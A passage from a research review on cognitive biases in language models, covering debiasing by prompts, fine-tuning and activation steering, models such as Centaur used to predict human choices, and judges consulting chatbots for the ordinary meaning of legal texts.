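Zuo and colleagues instead had one of the six models talk to the patient, then had a second model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, read the conversation and choose the diagnosis. In the table, the "loss" is accuracy with unbiased patients minus accuracy with biased patients, in percentage points.

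| Model talking to the patient | Accuracy with biased patients, alone | Same, o1-mini deciding | Loss, alone | Loss, o1-mini deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.0% | 63.7% | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5% | 65.8% | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 67.2% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5% | 67.3% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | 75.5% | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 72.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |

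Part of the improvement is unrelated to bias, because o1-mini was better at these questions anyway and also raised accuracy with unbiased patients. The loss columns, which account for this, show a smaller loss for five models but a larger one for GPT-4o.

When o1-mini talked to the patients itself, it lost only 2.1 points. So it seems to have been misled partly by what the first model had said or failed to ask. But reasoning models don't always resist bias so well. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* tested reasoning versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and found that reasoning did not protect them.

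### Training the bias away

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so nobody has to remember a special prompt. A developer could train a model on pairs of questions that differ only in a misleading cue and reward it for giving the same correct answer to both. When Vo and colleagues tried to train away a model's favourite answers, training removed more of them than an instruction did, but most remained.

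Some kinds of fine-tuning can add biases. In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Maier concluded that asking people how much they like a model's answers isn't enough to catch such biases. A rater who sees only one wording of a dilemma can't notice that the model would give the opposite advice if the dilemma were reworded.

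Medical chatbots could have a similar problem. Zuo and colleagues warn that patients attached to a wrong diagnosis may rate a model highly for agreeing with them, and they recommend relying on feedback from experts.

### Steering away from a bias

Activation steering works without retraining. *CogBias* tested it on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B with four families of bias:

- **Judgement**, such as letting an irrelevant number shift an estimate.
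- **Information processing**, such as preferring whichever of two texts comes first.
- **Social**, such as filling gaps in a story with stereotypes, which is closer to prejudice than to the other biases here.
- **Response**, such as picking the first option in opinion questions.

The researchers first needed a direction for each family. They took between 214 and 3,000 questions and put two different pieces of advice in front of each one. For judgement, one version said that mental shortcuts usually give reasonable answers, and the other that they can lead to systematic errors. The researchers recorded the model's internal states at the end of each prompt and computed

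*v* = (average state after advice to trust the shortcut) − (average state after advice to distrust it).

While the model answered new questions, they replaced its state *h* at one layer with

*h*′ = *h* − *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength of the push. They tried 31 strengths at three early layers of each model, with 100 questions per family. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%.

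In Qwen, the best strength was 3.0 for the judgement and information-processing families of bias, but only 0.3 to 0.4 for the social and response families. *CogBias* interprets the first two families as deep reasoning shortcuts and the other two as shallower habits that come from later training.

The directions probably do not represent particular biases, however. When the researchers pushed the models in random directions instead, at a strength of 1.5, bias fell about as much. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the eight combinations of model and family, and in three of them the random directions did slightly better. A direction found for one family also worked almost as well on the others. *CogBias* acknowledges that the results are consistent with a general disturbance of the model, but maintains that the learned directions have a small advantage.

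A general disturbance could reduce the measured bias by damaging the model's ability to answer any question. In an early, rough trial, accuracy on ten simple questions, such as the capital of France, fell from 100% to 7% at a disturbance strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1 or more.

The main test of side effects used 25 sets of questions and tasks, but mostly with much weaker steering than the settings that produced the headline reductions in bias. For Llama, the test used a strength of 0.1, and those settings were 16 to 30 times as strong. The table shows the reduction in bias and the average change in accuracy (in percentage points) at the settings chosen for this test.

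| Family | Llama: less bias | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: less bias | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 6.2% | +0.1 | 13.5% | −19.0 |
| Information processing | 4.7% | +0.3 | 12.8% | −10.8 |
| Social | 8.7% | −0.9 | 14.3% | −0.3 |
| Response | 7.1% | 0.0 | 15.1% | −1.1 |

Llama kept its abilities when steering removed only 5% to 9% of its bias, but nobody measured those abilities at the steering strengths that removed 26% or more. Steering Qwen against judgement biases lowered its score by 50.5 points on MedQA, the set of medical questions that Zuo and colleagues used. A hospital that steered a model this way to reduce bias would get far worse diagnoses.

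Steering against belief bias worked better. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment, it greatly reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect without lowering its accuracy on the arguments.

### Moderating instead of removing

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question whether developers should try to remove every cognitive bias. They argue that such efforts rest on two doubtful assumptions: that these biases do no good, and that a model without them would be neutral.

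They dispute the first assumption, pointing out that shortcuts usually lead people to satisfactory decisions. Even framing can be useful. A doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate because the treatment compares well with the alternatives, so a patient who finds it more attractive is responding to information that the wording conveys. But this defence works only when someone chose the words for such a reason, so it wouldn't justify changing the recommendation because a leaflet happened to print the death rate.

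They challenge the second with the example of a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians and could swerve and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction would drive on, but a car programmed to swerve wouldn't be neutral either. Correcting a bias means choosing a norm, and people disagree about norms. This is a good argument against treating omission bias as a simple defect. It is a weaker argument against correcting the yes–no bias, because someone can want the same advice for the same situation without taking sides on when harm is permissible.

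Dentella and colleagues also ask why anyone should remove biases from models when people have those biases by nature and are unlikely to learn them from a machine. One answer is that a patient can act on a model's biased recommendation without becoming more biased.

They describe keeping the biases that work well in practice, instead of removing them all. They admit that what works well depends on the situation and on who is judging. Their article contains no experiment, so it doesn't show that any particular bias improves a model's decisions. The drop on questions about immediate rewards offers some indirect support, since *CogBias* suggests that debiasing instructions may interfere with valid shortcuts. But that test scored a model on whether it gave the same answer with and without the trigger, so the drop doesn't show that the shortcuts were valid.

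Reducing a bias can also make a model too rigid. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* gave ten medical cases to reasoning models and compared their answers with those of 2,507 physicians. One model reduced six of the ten biases, but its recommendations were inflexible. A model that always recommends surgery will show no framing effect, because its answer never changes. The models' answers also differed significantly from the physicians' in every case, so reducing bias didn't make the models better at predicting what doctors would do.

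### Can a bias be switched on and off?

A system that uses human-like biases for some tasks must reproduce them when predicting how people will reason and suppress them when someone needs a sound answer. Prompts, steering and separate models could each do this in principle.

Prompts seem better at inducing a tendency than removing it. Sumita and colleagues also tried telling models to answer as they believed most people would. In one test, the prompt claimed that most people preferred one of two texts. GPT-3.5 followed this claim, regardless of which text it named, for 52% of pairs without the instruction and 96% with it. The instruction failed to debias the model, but the model responded sensibly to a request for the majority's opinion. The same instruction reduced GPT-3.5's preference for answers labelled as its own from 7.6% to 1.4%, so a prompt meant to induce one human tendency may weaken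 another.

Switching off a bias with a prompt is less reliable, as the general warning to the OpenAI model showed. A prompt that helps one model can also hurt another. The instruction to separate facts from opinions raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by 2.0 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 2.9.

Steering looks more like a real switch, because a developer can change *α* for each request and might strengthen a bias by adding its direction instead of subtracting it. But if random directions work about as well as learned ones, the method in *CogBias* can't control each bias separately. The directions for validity and plausibility are more promising, since adding or subtracting them could change a model's verdict on an argument.

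Steering also has to be set up again for each model. The directions in Llama and Qwen were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01. Within a model, the reductions in bias carried over to held-out question templates, but these came from the same collections as the others, so this is weaker evidence than a test in a real clinic or on a different kind of task. People who use a commercial model through its website can't steer it, because they have no access to its internal states.

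The cleanest way to separate predicting what people will do from giving them advice is to use a different model for each. In Cheung and colleagues' last study, the three versions of Llama 3.1 differed greatly in their biases despite having the same pretraining. A company could use a version like Centaur for prediction and another for advice, and a user or developer could often use a setting to choose the model in advance. The two models would also need separate conversations. In the medical simulation, o1-mini did much worse with biased patients when it inherited another model's conversation than when it ran its own.

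None of these studies tested whether a single system can both reason correctly and predict people's answers. A direct test could give a system the violinist problem and ask it half the time what follows from the premises and half the time what most volunteers will answer. The system would pass if it did as well on each question as a model built only for that kind of question, and still did so with new problems and wordings.

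## Predicting what people will judge and choose

Researchers have begun to use language models as simulated participants, which answer experiments or surveys in place of people. They are quick and cheap, but they are useful only if they answer as people would, and a model that reasons soundly can fail to reproduce the mistakes people make.

Suppose an experiment offers two lotteries. Lottery N pays 4 points with 80% probability and nothing otherwise. Lottery U pays 3 points for certain. N pays 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points on average, so anyone who maximises expected value will choose it, but many people prefer the certain 3 points. Suppose 65 out of 100 people do.

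A simulated participant that always maximises expected value forecasts that nobody will choose U. Running it repeatedly doesn't help, because it chooses N every time. A model that shares the human preference for certainty and always chooses U is also wrong, because it forecasts that all 100 people will choose U instead of 65. A model that would choose either lottery itself could give the right forecast.

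So having a bias is different from being able to predict it. A psychologist can forecast an error without making it, and a model can make an error without knowing how common it is among people. What a study measures depends on what the researchers ask:

| Question | What the answer shows |
|---|---|
| Which lottery do you choose? | Whether the model has the bias |
| You are a participant in a study. Which lottery do you choose? | Whether the model can act out the bias |
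| Which lottery would a participant choose, or what share of participants would choose U? | Whether the model can predict the bias |

### Expecting people to be rational

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 9,831 choices between gambles. At least 15 people had faced each choice, five times each. The researchers asked models what a participant would choose, what proportion of participants would choose each gamble, and what the model itself would choose. The models answered either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The models all date from 2024 and are long out of date.

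The table shows correlations for the models' predictions of a participant's choice.

| | With people's choices, immediate | With people's choices, after reasoning | With expected value, immediate | With expected value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

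People's choices correlated only 0.48 with expected value. The published errors imply that most people chose the gamble with the higher expected value on about 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o, after reasoning, predicted that choice on about 97%. It was therefore wrong on nearly all the problems where most people chose the gamble with the lower expected value.

Reasoning made the models' predictions correlate better with people's choices, but it moved them much further towards the choices that maximize expected value. It also made the predictions too certain, because models that reasoned gave the same answer every time, in effect forecasting that everyone would choose the same gamble. Reasoning raised the average squared error against people's choices for both Llama models and GPT-4 Turbo, in GPT-4 Turbo's case from 0.14 to 0.16. When these three models answered immediately, their answers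 varied, and the researchers averaged them into less extreme forecasts.

The models gave similar answers when choosing for themselves. After reasoning, GPT-4o's own choices correlated 0.90 with expected value. So these models neither showed the human tendencies nor predicted them in others. Their immediate answers were less rational, but not in a particularly human way, since GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions matched people's actual choices better than its predictions for people did.

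People also overestimate how rational other people are. In another experiment, the models saw which of several sets of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those people drew from the same choices. Assuming that people choose rationally therefore leads to poor predictions of what they will choose, but good predictions of what they will infer from someone else's choice.

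Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may get their mistaken picture of people from books and articles, because editors remove mistakes before publication. But a model that reasons in writing doesn't have to predict that people will choose the gamble with the higher expected value. It will tend to recommend the better gamble if it reasons about which one is better, though training can get it to reason about what people do instead. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a model on people's risky choices, and the model's written reasoning helped it predict those choices accurately.

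### Acting human and acting biased

Researchers can also tell a model to play the participant instead of asking it for a prediction. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* did this for 1,648 people who had each made a choice while chatting with a bot. Three of the six choices tested framing. One was between a plan with a certain outcome and a plan that was a gamble. Another involved a restaurant whose distance was given in miles or in minutes. The third was between travelling by car and by public transport, with or without a reminder about the environment.

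Before the choice, some people answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare musicians described in terms of one another (the third plays as many shows as the second, for half the pay of the first) and remember the details of the fourth. The second group reported a much higher mental load.

The models received each person's demographic details and the conversation up to the choice, with one of three instructions. They were to be a participant in a study, a human participant answering naturally, or a human "highly susceptible to cognitive biases such as framing, status quo bias, and anchoring". The researchers measured the effect of a change in wording by

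*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people choosing an option under the two wordings. An *h* of 0 means no effect, and the largest possible value is about 3.14. The table shows the results for people and for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Choice and preceding chat | People | "Participant" | "Answer naturally" | "Susceptible to biases" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, easy | 0.21 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
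| Plans, demanding | 0.73 | 2.45 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| Restaurant, easy | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| Restaurant, demanding | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Transport, easy | 0.23 | 2.22 | 2.09 | 0.35 |
| Transport, demanding | 0.57 | 1.98 | 1.82 | 0.74 |

When biases weren't mentioned, GPT-4.1 greatly exaggerated people's framing effects on the plans and the journey. Mentioning biases brought both effects closer to the human ones, and both then increased under mental load, as they did in people. But mentioning biases also gave GPT-4.1 a strong framing effect on the restaurant question, where the effect in people wasn't statistically significant.

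The researchers counted only whether an effect was present or absent, so they preferred the two instructions that didn't mention bias. They tested six choices, each after an easy chat and after a demanding one, which made 12 cases. GPT-4.1 matched people in 9 cases with either of those instructions and in 7 when told to be biased. The newer GPT-5 matched people in 4 and 5 cases with the instructions that didn't mention bias and in 8 when told to be biased, so a more recent model wasn't necessarily better at imitating people.

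The other three choices tested status quo bias. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports the same 1,100 people's answers in more detail. The percentages below are for people who had the easy chat.

| Option | Chosen when it was the status quo | Chosen when the alternative was |
|---|---|---|
| Spending 60% of a road safety budget on cars and 40% on highways | 51% | 14% |
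| Keeping or buying a moderate-risk investment | 74% | 22% |
| Working at College A | 70% | 53% |

Both papers report no status quo bias on the investment question, even though it produced the largest shift. Their effect sizes match a different comparison, which for the investments is between the 74% who stayed with the moderate-risk option and the 78% who stayed with the high-risk one. These figures are close because people strongly favored whichever option was the status quo.

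GPT-4.1 also scored near zero on the investment question, which the papers count as correctly matching unbiased people. But it predicted individual choices there correctly 76% of the time, the same rate as always predicting that people would keep what they had, or choose the moderate risk if they were starting afresh. So GPT-4.1 may well have had a strong status quo bias, as people did. The papers' scores for these three choices therefore can't show how closely the models matched people. The choice percentages do support the finding that mental load had little effect on people's status quo bias.

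The models were poor at predicting how individuals would differ. When Pilli and Nallur replaced people's side of the conversation with random text, the predictions became only slightly worse. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted the choices of 72% of individuals on the budget question, but always predicting an even split between cars and highways would have been correct for 73%.

### Training a model on ten million choices

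A developer can also train a model to answer as people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* with Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. To train it, they rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants. The collection, Psych-101, includes experiments on gambling, memory, learning and planning. The choice between lotteries N and U is a shortened example from Psych-101; the participant took the certain 3 points.

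Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and the keys they pressed. Centaur learned only from its errors in predicting the key presses, so it learned to predict human behaviour rather than to imitate the instructions. The researchers left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

They scored predictions by the negative log-likelihood,

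−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ,

where *T* is the number of choices and *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower is better. If 65% of people choose lottery U, different forecasts get these scores:

| Forecast probability of choosing U | Average score |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.97 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 65% | 0.65 |
| 95% | 1.08 |

A model scores worst if it is nearly certain that people will maximise expected value. It also scores worse than a forecast of 50% if it is nearly certain that they will take the safe option, even though most people do. Training on this score therefore rewards a model for learning how common a tendency is, as well as its direction.

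Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The corresponding average negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better, were 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

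Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that differed from its training data. It was trained on a game about spaceships, and it predicted choices better than Llama when magic carpets replaced the spaceships (0.51 against 0.63). Its training data also included choices between two slot machines and among four or more, and it predicted choices among three better than Llama did (0.42 against 0.62).

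Centaur did less well on the test closest to the puzzles about violinists and playing cards. Binz and colleagues kept logical reasoning out of the training data, then tested Centaur on questions based on the American law school admission test. Fine-tuning on choices improved the score from Llama's 1.92 to 1.65 (lower is better). But if the questions had that test's usual five options, giving each option a 20% probability would have scored ln 5 ≈ 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

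### Predicting the next move and playing the whole game

For most of these scores, Centaur was given what the person had done so far. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that a simulated participant must also behave like a person when it is given only its own earlier choices. For example, one of two slot machines might pay better for 50 rounds, and then the other. A player might notice and change machines once, in round 56 of 100. A program that always predicts that the player will repeat their last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, but if it plays the game itself, it never changes machines.

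Centaur had a milder version of this problem. When Namazova and colleagues let it play such a game, it adapted only weakly after the reversal. In some runs it stuck to one machine throughout, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The original Llama predicted choices less well but adapted in a more human-like way. The comparison data for this game came from a simple mathematical model of learning, not from people, although other experiments have shown that people adapt within several rounds.

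Another test used human data from the horizon task, in which players have either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the task itself, it didn't explore more with six choices. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people when it had to follow a rule or notice that the rule had changed.

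Binz and colleagues had also tested Centaur on the horizon task, with more favourable results. It averaged 54.1 points against people's 52.8 and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The two teams measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. A player can score about as many points as people do without changing its behaviour between short and long games as they do. Someone who wants to try out an experiment before running it usually cares about that change, because the experiment is designed to measure it.

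Liu and Ding (2025) question whether Centaur understands its instructions in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they changed multiple-choice questions from its training data to include the instruction "Please choose option A", which a model that understood the task should obey. Ding compares Centaur to a student who has prepared so much for an exam that they can guess the answers without understanding the material.

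People almost never get such an instruction in a real experiment, so failing to follow it doesn't necessarily make Centaur's ordinary predictions less accurate. It would matter to a psychologist whose new experiment differs from old ones only in what participants are told to do. The good results with magic carpets don't show whether Centaur could predict behavior in that experiment, because the story changed but the task stayed the same.

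According to a news story in Science (2025), critics say that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person can and respond at superhuman speed. Some of the researchers who doubt the model still value Psych-101 as a dataset.

Others are more optimistic about using Centaur to simulate people. According to *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), Centaur and similar models generate data that is often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour. The paper proposes simulating particular kinds of participant, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits doing a planning task. Such simulations would need to reproduce differences between people accurately, but the conversation studies found little sign that GPT models could use a short chat to tell people apart.

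### Predicting a choice and explaining it

Centaur's success at predicting human behaviour doesn't show that it reaches its answers the way people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also disputes that similar behaviour implies similar mechanisms.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it, and identifying what actually led to it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that someone will choose lottery U and writes that the person dislikes uncertainty. The person might instead have treated the 80% chance as smaller than it is, or not bothered to do the multiplication. All three explanations fit the choice, so the correct prediction and plausible reason don't show which is true.

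Wang wants anyone who claims to have an explanation to say what it is about, rule out the possibility that the system only predicts and then adds a story, choose a test that suits the claim, and limit the conclusion to the kind of task tested. For the lottery, one could offer a choice between 3.2 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4. Both options now average 3.2 points, so someone who just hadn't multiplied loses nothing by taking the safe option, while someone who dislikes uncertainty should be willing to give up some points for it.

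A study of shopping shows that the difference between prediction and explanation also has practical consequences. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose for themselves between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. A sentence before the choice presented the purchase as either a treat or a practical necessity.

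According to the theory the researchers used, people who see a purchase as a treat pay more attention to quality and less to price. They choose the fancy jam over the standard one when

*α*_Q(*q*₁ − *q*₀) > *α*_P(*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where *q* is quality, *p* is price, and *α*_Q and *α*_P are the weights the buyer gives them. The subscript 1 marks the fancy jam and 0 the standard one.

All 12 models chose the better product more often when it was a treat, on average more than twice as often. But in the ten models that could be analyzed more closely, only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence type showed both greater sensitivity to quality and lower sensitivity to price. About 25% would do so if the direction of each change were random. Neither larger size nor written reasoning reliably made the models more human-like.

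Suppose the fancy jam is 30 points better in quality than the standard jam and costs $3 more. Two shoppers both start with weights of 1 for quality and 12 for price, so they buy the standard jam (30 against 36). When the purchase is described as a treat, the first shopper changes the weights to 1.2 and 10, while the second keeps the old weights but adds a flat 10 points to the fancy jam. Both now buy the fancy jam, the first by 36 to 30 and the second by 40 to 36. If the shop raises the price difference to $3.50, the first shopper still buys the fancy jam (36 against 35), but the second goes back to the standard one (40 against 42). A model that matches people's choices at current prices can therefore mispredict what they will buy when prices change.

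Sun and colleagues didn't test people on the products in their study. They used the theory, which earlier experiments support, as their standard for human choices, so a mismatch could also mean that the theory doesn't describe how people would choose between these products.

Models can still help researchers find explanations. The Centaur team prompted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to describe how people had chosen between products rated by four experts. In its description, people counted positive ratings and used the best expert only to break ties. The team then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule didn't. In those cases, people had followed the better expert against the majority. A formula that combined both habits was understandable to people and fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

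Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, go further and conclude that language models may embody a new theory of how people represent logical concepts. In their experiments, people and models saw examples of an invented word, such as "wudsy", and had to work out its meaning, which might be "blue or small, but not both". Language models fitted people's answers at least as well as the best existing models, which have logical concepts built in, and differed from them in their predictions about which rules people infer. On Wang's standard, this good fit makes the theory a hypothesis worth testing but does not yet make it an explanation.

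### Exaggerated effects and missing variety

Someone planning an experiment needs to know how large an effect will be and how much people will differ. The most common measure of similarity can hide both. For the *CogGym* experiments, Wu and colleagues mainly report R², which compares patterns of average answers. If people rate three actions 40, 50 and 60 on average and a model rates them 20, 50 and 80, R² is a perfect 1, although the differences between the model's ratings are three times as large.

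Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times on every question and found that its answers varied little. They therefore also asked the models to predict how people's answers would be distributed. In this task, a model predicts the experiment's results instead of taking part in it, which avoids the problem of a thousand copies of a model all choosing the same lottery.

Exaggerated effects can ruin a plan. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *h* at the usual 5% level of significance, an experiment needs about

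*n* = 15.7 / *h*²

people in each group. For the choice between the two plans after an easy chat, GPT-4.1's *h* of 1.77 suggests that five people per group would be enough. With the human *h* of 0.21, the experiment would need more than 350.

More varied training data may help. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes successors to Centaur trained on social surveys with demographic details or on social media. Some of these models are designed to predict individuals. The choice of starting model may also matter, since base models predict people's responses slightly better than versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

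### Building human limits into a model

If a model predicts people badly because it is too capable, one remedy is to make it less capable. Oh and Linzen propose this for reading in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. Researchers usually estimate how hard a word is to read by its surprisal,

−log₂ P(word, given the preceding words).

In the sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace, a model that gives "Tupelo" a 90% probability assigns it a surprisal of 0.15 bits. This predicts that readers will hardly slow down. But for a reader who would give "Tupelo" a 5% probability, the surprisal is 4.3 bits, and the word takes noticeably longer to read.

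Oh and Linzen trace the problem to two kinds of memory. Models retain far more facts and phrases from their training than people do from a lifetime of reading, and they keep a much more exact record of the preceding words in a text. Oh and Linzen recommend models with human-like limits on both kinds of memory, and call for new experiments on people because existing reading data aren't good enough to show whether a model has the right limits.

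Centaur's recall of digits suggests that memory limits matter outside reading too. Training on millions of human choices taught it a great deal about what people do, but apparently didn't make its memory as limited as a person's. A designer could restrict how much of the preceding text a model can use, instead of relying on training to make it forget as people do.

The alternative is to keep the capable model and ask it to predict what less capable people will do. This may work for well-known biases, because psychologists have written at length about them. It seems less promising for predicting how long a reader will pause at a particular word, which people can't report accurately and seldom write about. Liu and colleagues' results show that, at least with models from 2024, it can fail even for gambles, despite the enormous literature on risky choice.

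A fair comparison would give the same new problems to a model with built-in limits and to a more capable model asked to predict people's answers, then score both against new human data. None of these studies did this. For now, the case for building in limits is strongest for reading, where models with less training have already predicted people's behavior better than models with more training.

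## Finding the ordinary meaning of legal texts

When people disagree about what a contract or statute covers, courts often look for the text's ordinary meaning, which is how an ordinary speaker of the language would understand the words. In 2020, Chief Justice John Roberts of the US Supreme Court suggested from the bench that the most useful way to settle such questions might be to "take a poll of 100 ordinary" English speakers, according to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025).

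Finding the ordinary meaning of legal texts is a strong case for human-likeness in models. When a court wants to know what the public takes "landscaping" to mean, the public can't be wrong, because its understanding is the standard. A medical diagnosis is different because a scan may show that it is wrong. A model that read legal texts as the public does could serve as a cheap panel of simulated participants.

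Legal scholars disagree about how far a poll should bind a court. Even those who favor using polls would face close cases. If 55% of the public reads a text one way, a poll of 100 people has about a 13% chance of showing a majority for the other reading.

### What Judge Newsom asked

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman propose using language models to interpret contracts. They argue that a model needn't be perfectly accurate to be useful, as long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives.

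In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, took up the idea in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* James Snell had installed a ground-level trampoline with a retaining wall and a wooden border, and was later sued over a child's injury. His insurance covered "landscaping", but the lower court had consulted dictionaries and decided that this work wasn't landscaping.

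Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful. Definitions that require plants or other natural features leave out walkways and garden lights, and regrading a yard to keep water away from the house doesn't count if landscaping must improve an area's appearance. So one of his clerks asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer included changes made for practical purposes as well as for looks, and gave paths and fences as examples. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard gave a similar definition but was less definite about the trampoline.

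These answers did not affect the result. Snell had stated in his insurance application that he didn't install recreational equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy, so he lost. Newsom agreed with that decision and described his experiment in a separate opinion. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* quotes his only proposal, to consider whether models might provide "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation.

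Newsom went further in *United States v. Deleon*, which the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided that September. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and the sentencing guidelines called for a longer sentence if the robber had "physically restrained" anyone. Newsom asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash for the ordinary meaning of that phrase, ten times each. Their wording varied, but the answers consistently described bodily contact or a physical device or barrier. Another judge had reached much the same definition by looking up the two words separately.

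Under that definition, pointing a gun isn't enough. Newsom still voted to uphold the longer sentence because earlier decisions required it. He thought the full court should overrule those decisions, but the Eleventh Circuit (2025) was still applying one of them in October 2025. Newsom described the role of models as "auxiliary", and he didn't let a chatbot decide either case.

Newsom took comfort in the small differences between the thirty answers. He argued that if one could survey every speaker of American English, their definitions would also differ in the details and share a common core. But people's definitions differ because they understand words differently, while a chatbot's answers differ from run to run because, as he explains, its settings add some randomness. If 40% of the public thought that holding someone at gunpoint was physical restraint, ten answers from one model might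 not show this.

Newsom trusted models mainly because they learn from a huge range of everyday writing. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a model asked to define a word probably draws on what people have written about the word, such as dictionary entries, rather than on how people use it. If so, Newsom may have been getting a summary of the dictionaries he had found disappointing.

### The replies

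Scholars have mostly urged caution. *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, is among the main critical replies. As Purushothama and colleagues summarise it, the article argues that models don't always answer consistently, and that even a consistent answer may not accurately measure what people understand. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, add that private interests shape the models. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot may change its answers about a word even if the public still uses the word in the same way. Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, concludes that widespread adoption is undesirable for now.

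Supporters have replied with evidence that models can reproduce the public's judgements even where these depart from legal doctrine. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) used models to repeat three published studies of lay judgement, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Law textbooks teach that carelessness is mainly a matter of weighing costs against benefits, but people care more about whether someone did what others normally do. The models' judgements showed the same priority, as well as people's tendency to judge hidden fees more enforceable than fair. Both patterns would be useful to a court that wanted to know what the public thinks.

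Whether courts can use models in this way remains an open question in practice. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, published in *Colorado Lawyer* in August 2026, was still examining it.

### A test on 138 insurance claims

Purushothama and colleagues tested whether models answer consistently and whether they agree with people. They used 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies, in which a policyholder makes a claim that the policy may or may not cover. In one, a policy covers accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages the owner's satellite navigation system. An earlier study had put these scenarios to about 1,340 Americans, who could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide". Each scenario received an average of 30 answers.

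The researchers gave 15 models each scenario in nine wordings. In the plainest, they asked whether the person was covered, "yes or no". In others, they reversed this to "no or yes", asked whether the person was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered options A and B in either order. The models were GPT-4, GPT-2 and 13 versions of Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma with up to 70 billion parameters, all now long out of date. The team chose models with little training beyond pretraining and instruction tuning to test the claim that reading a vast amount of text is enough.

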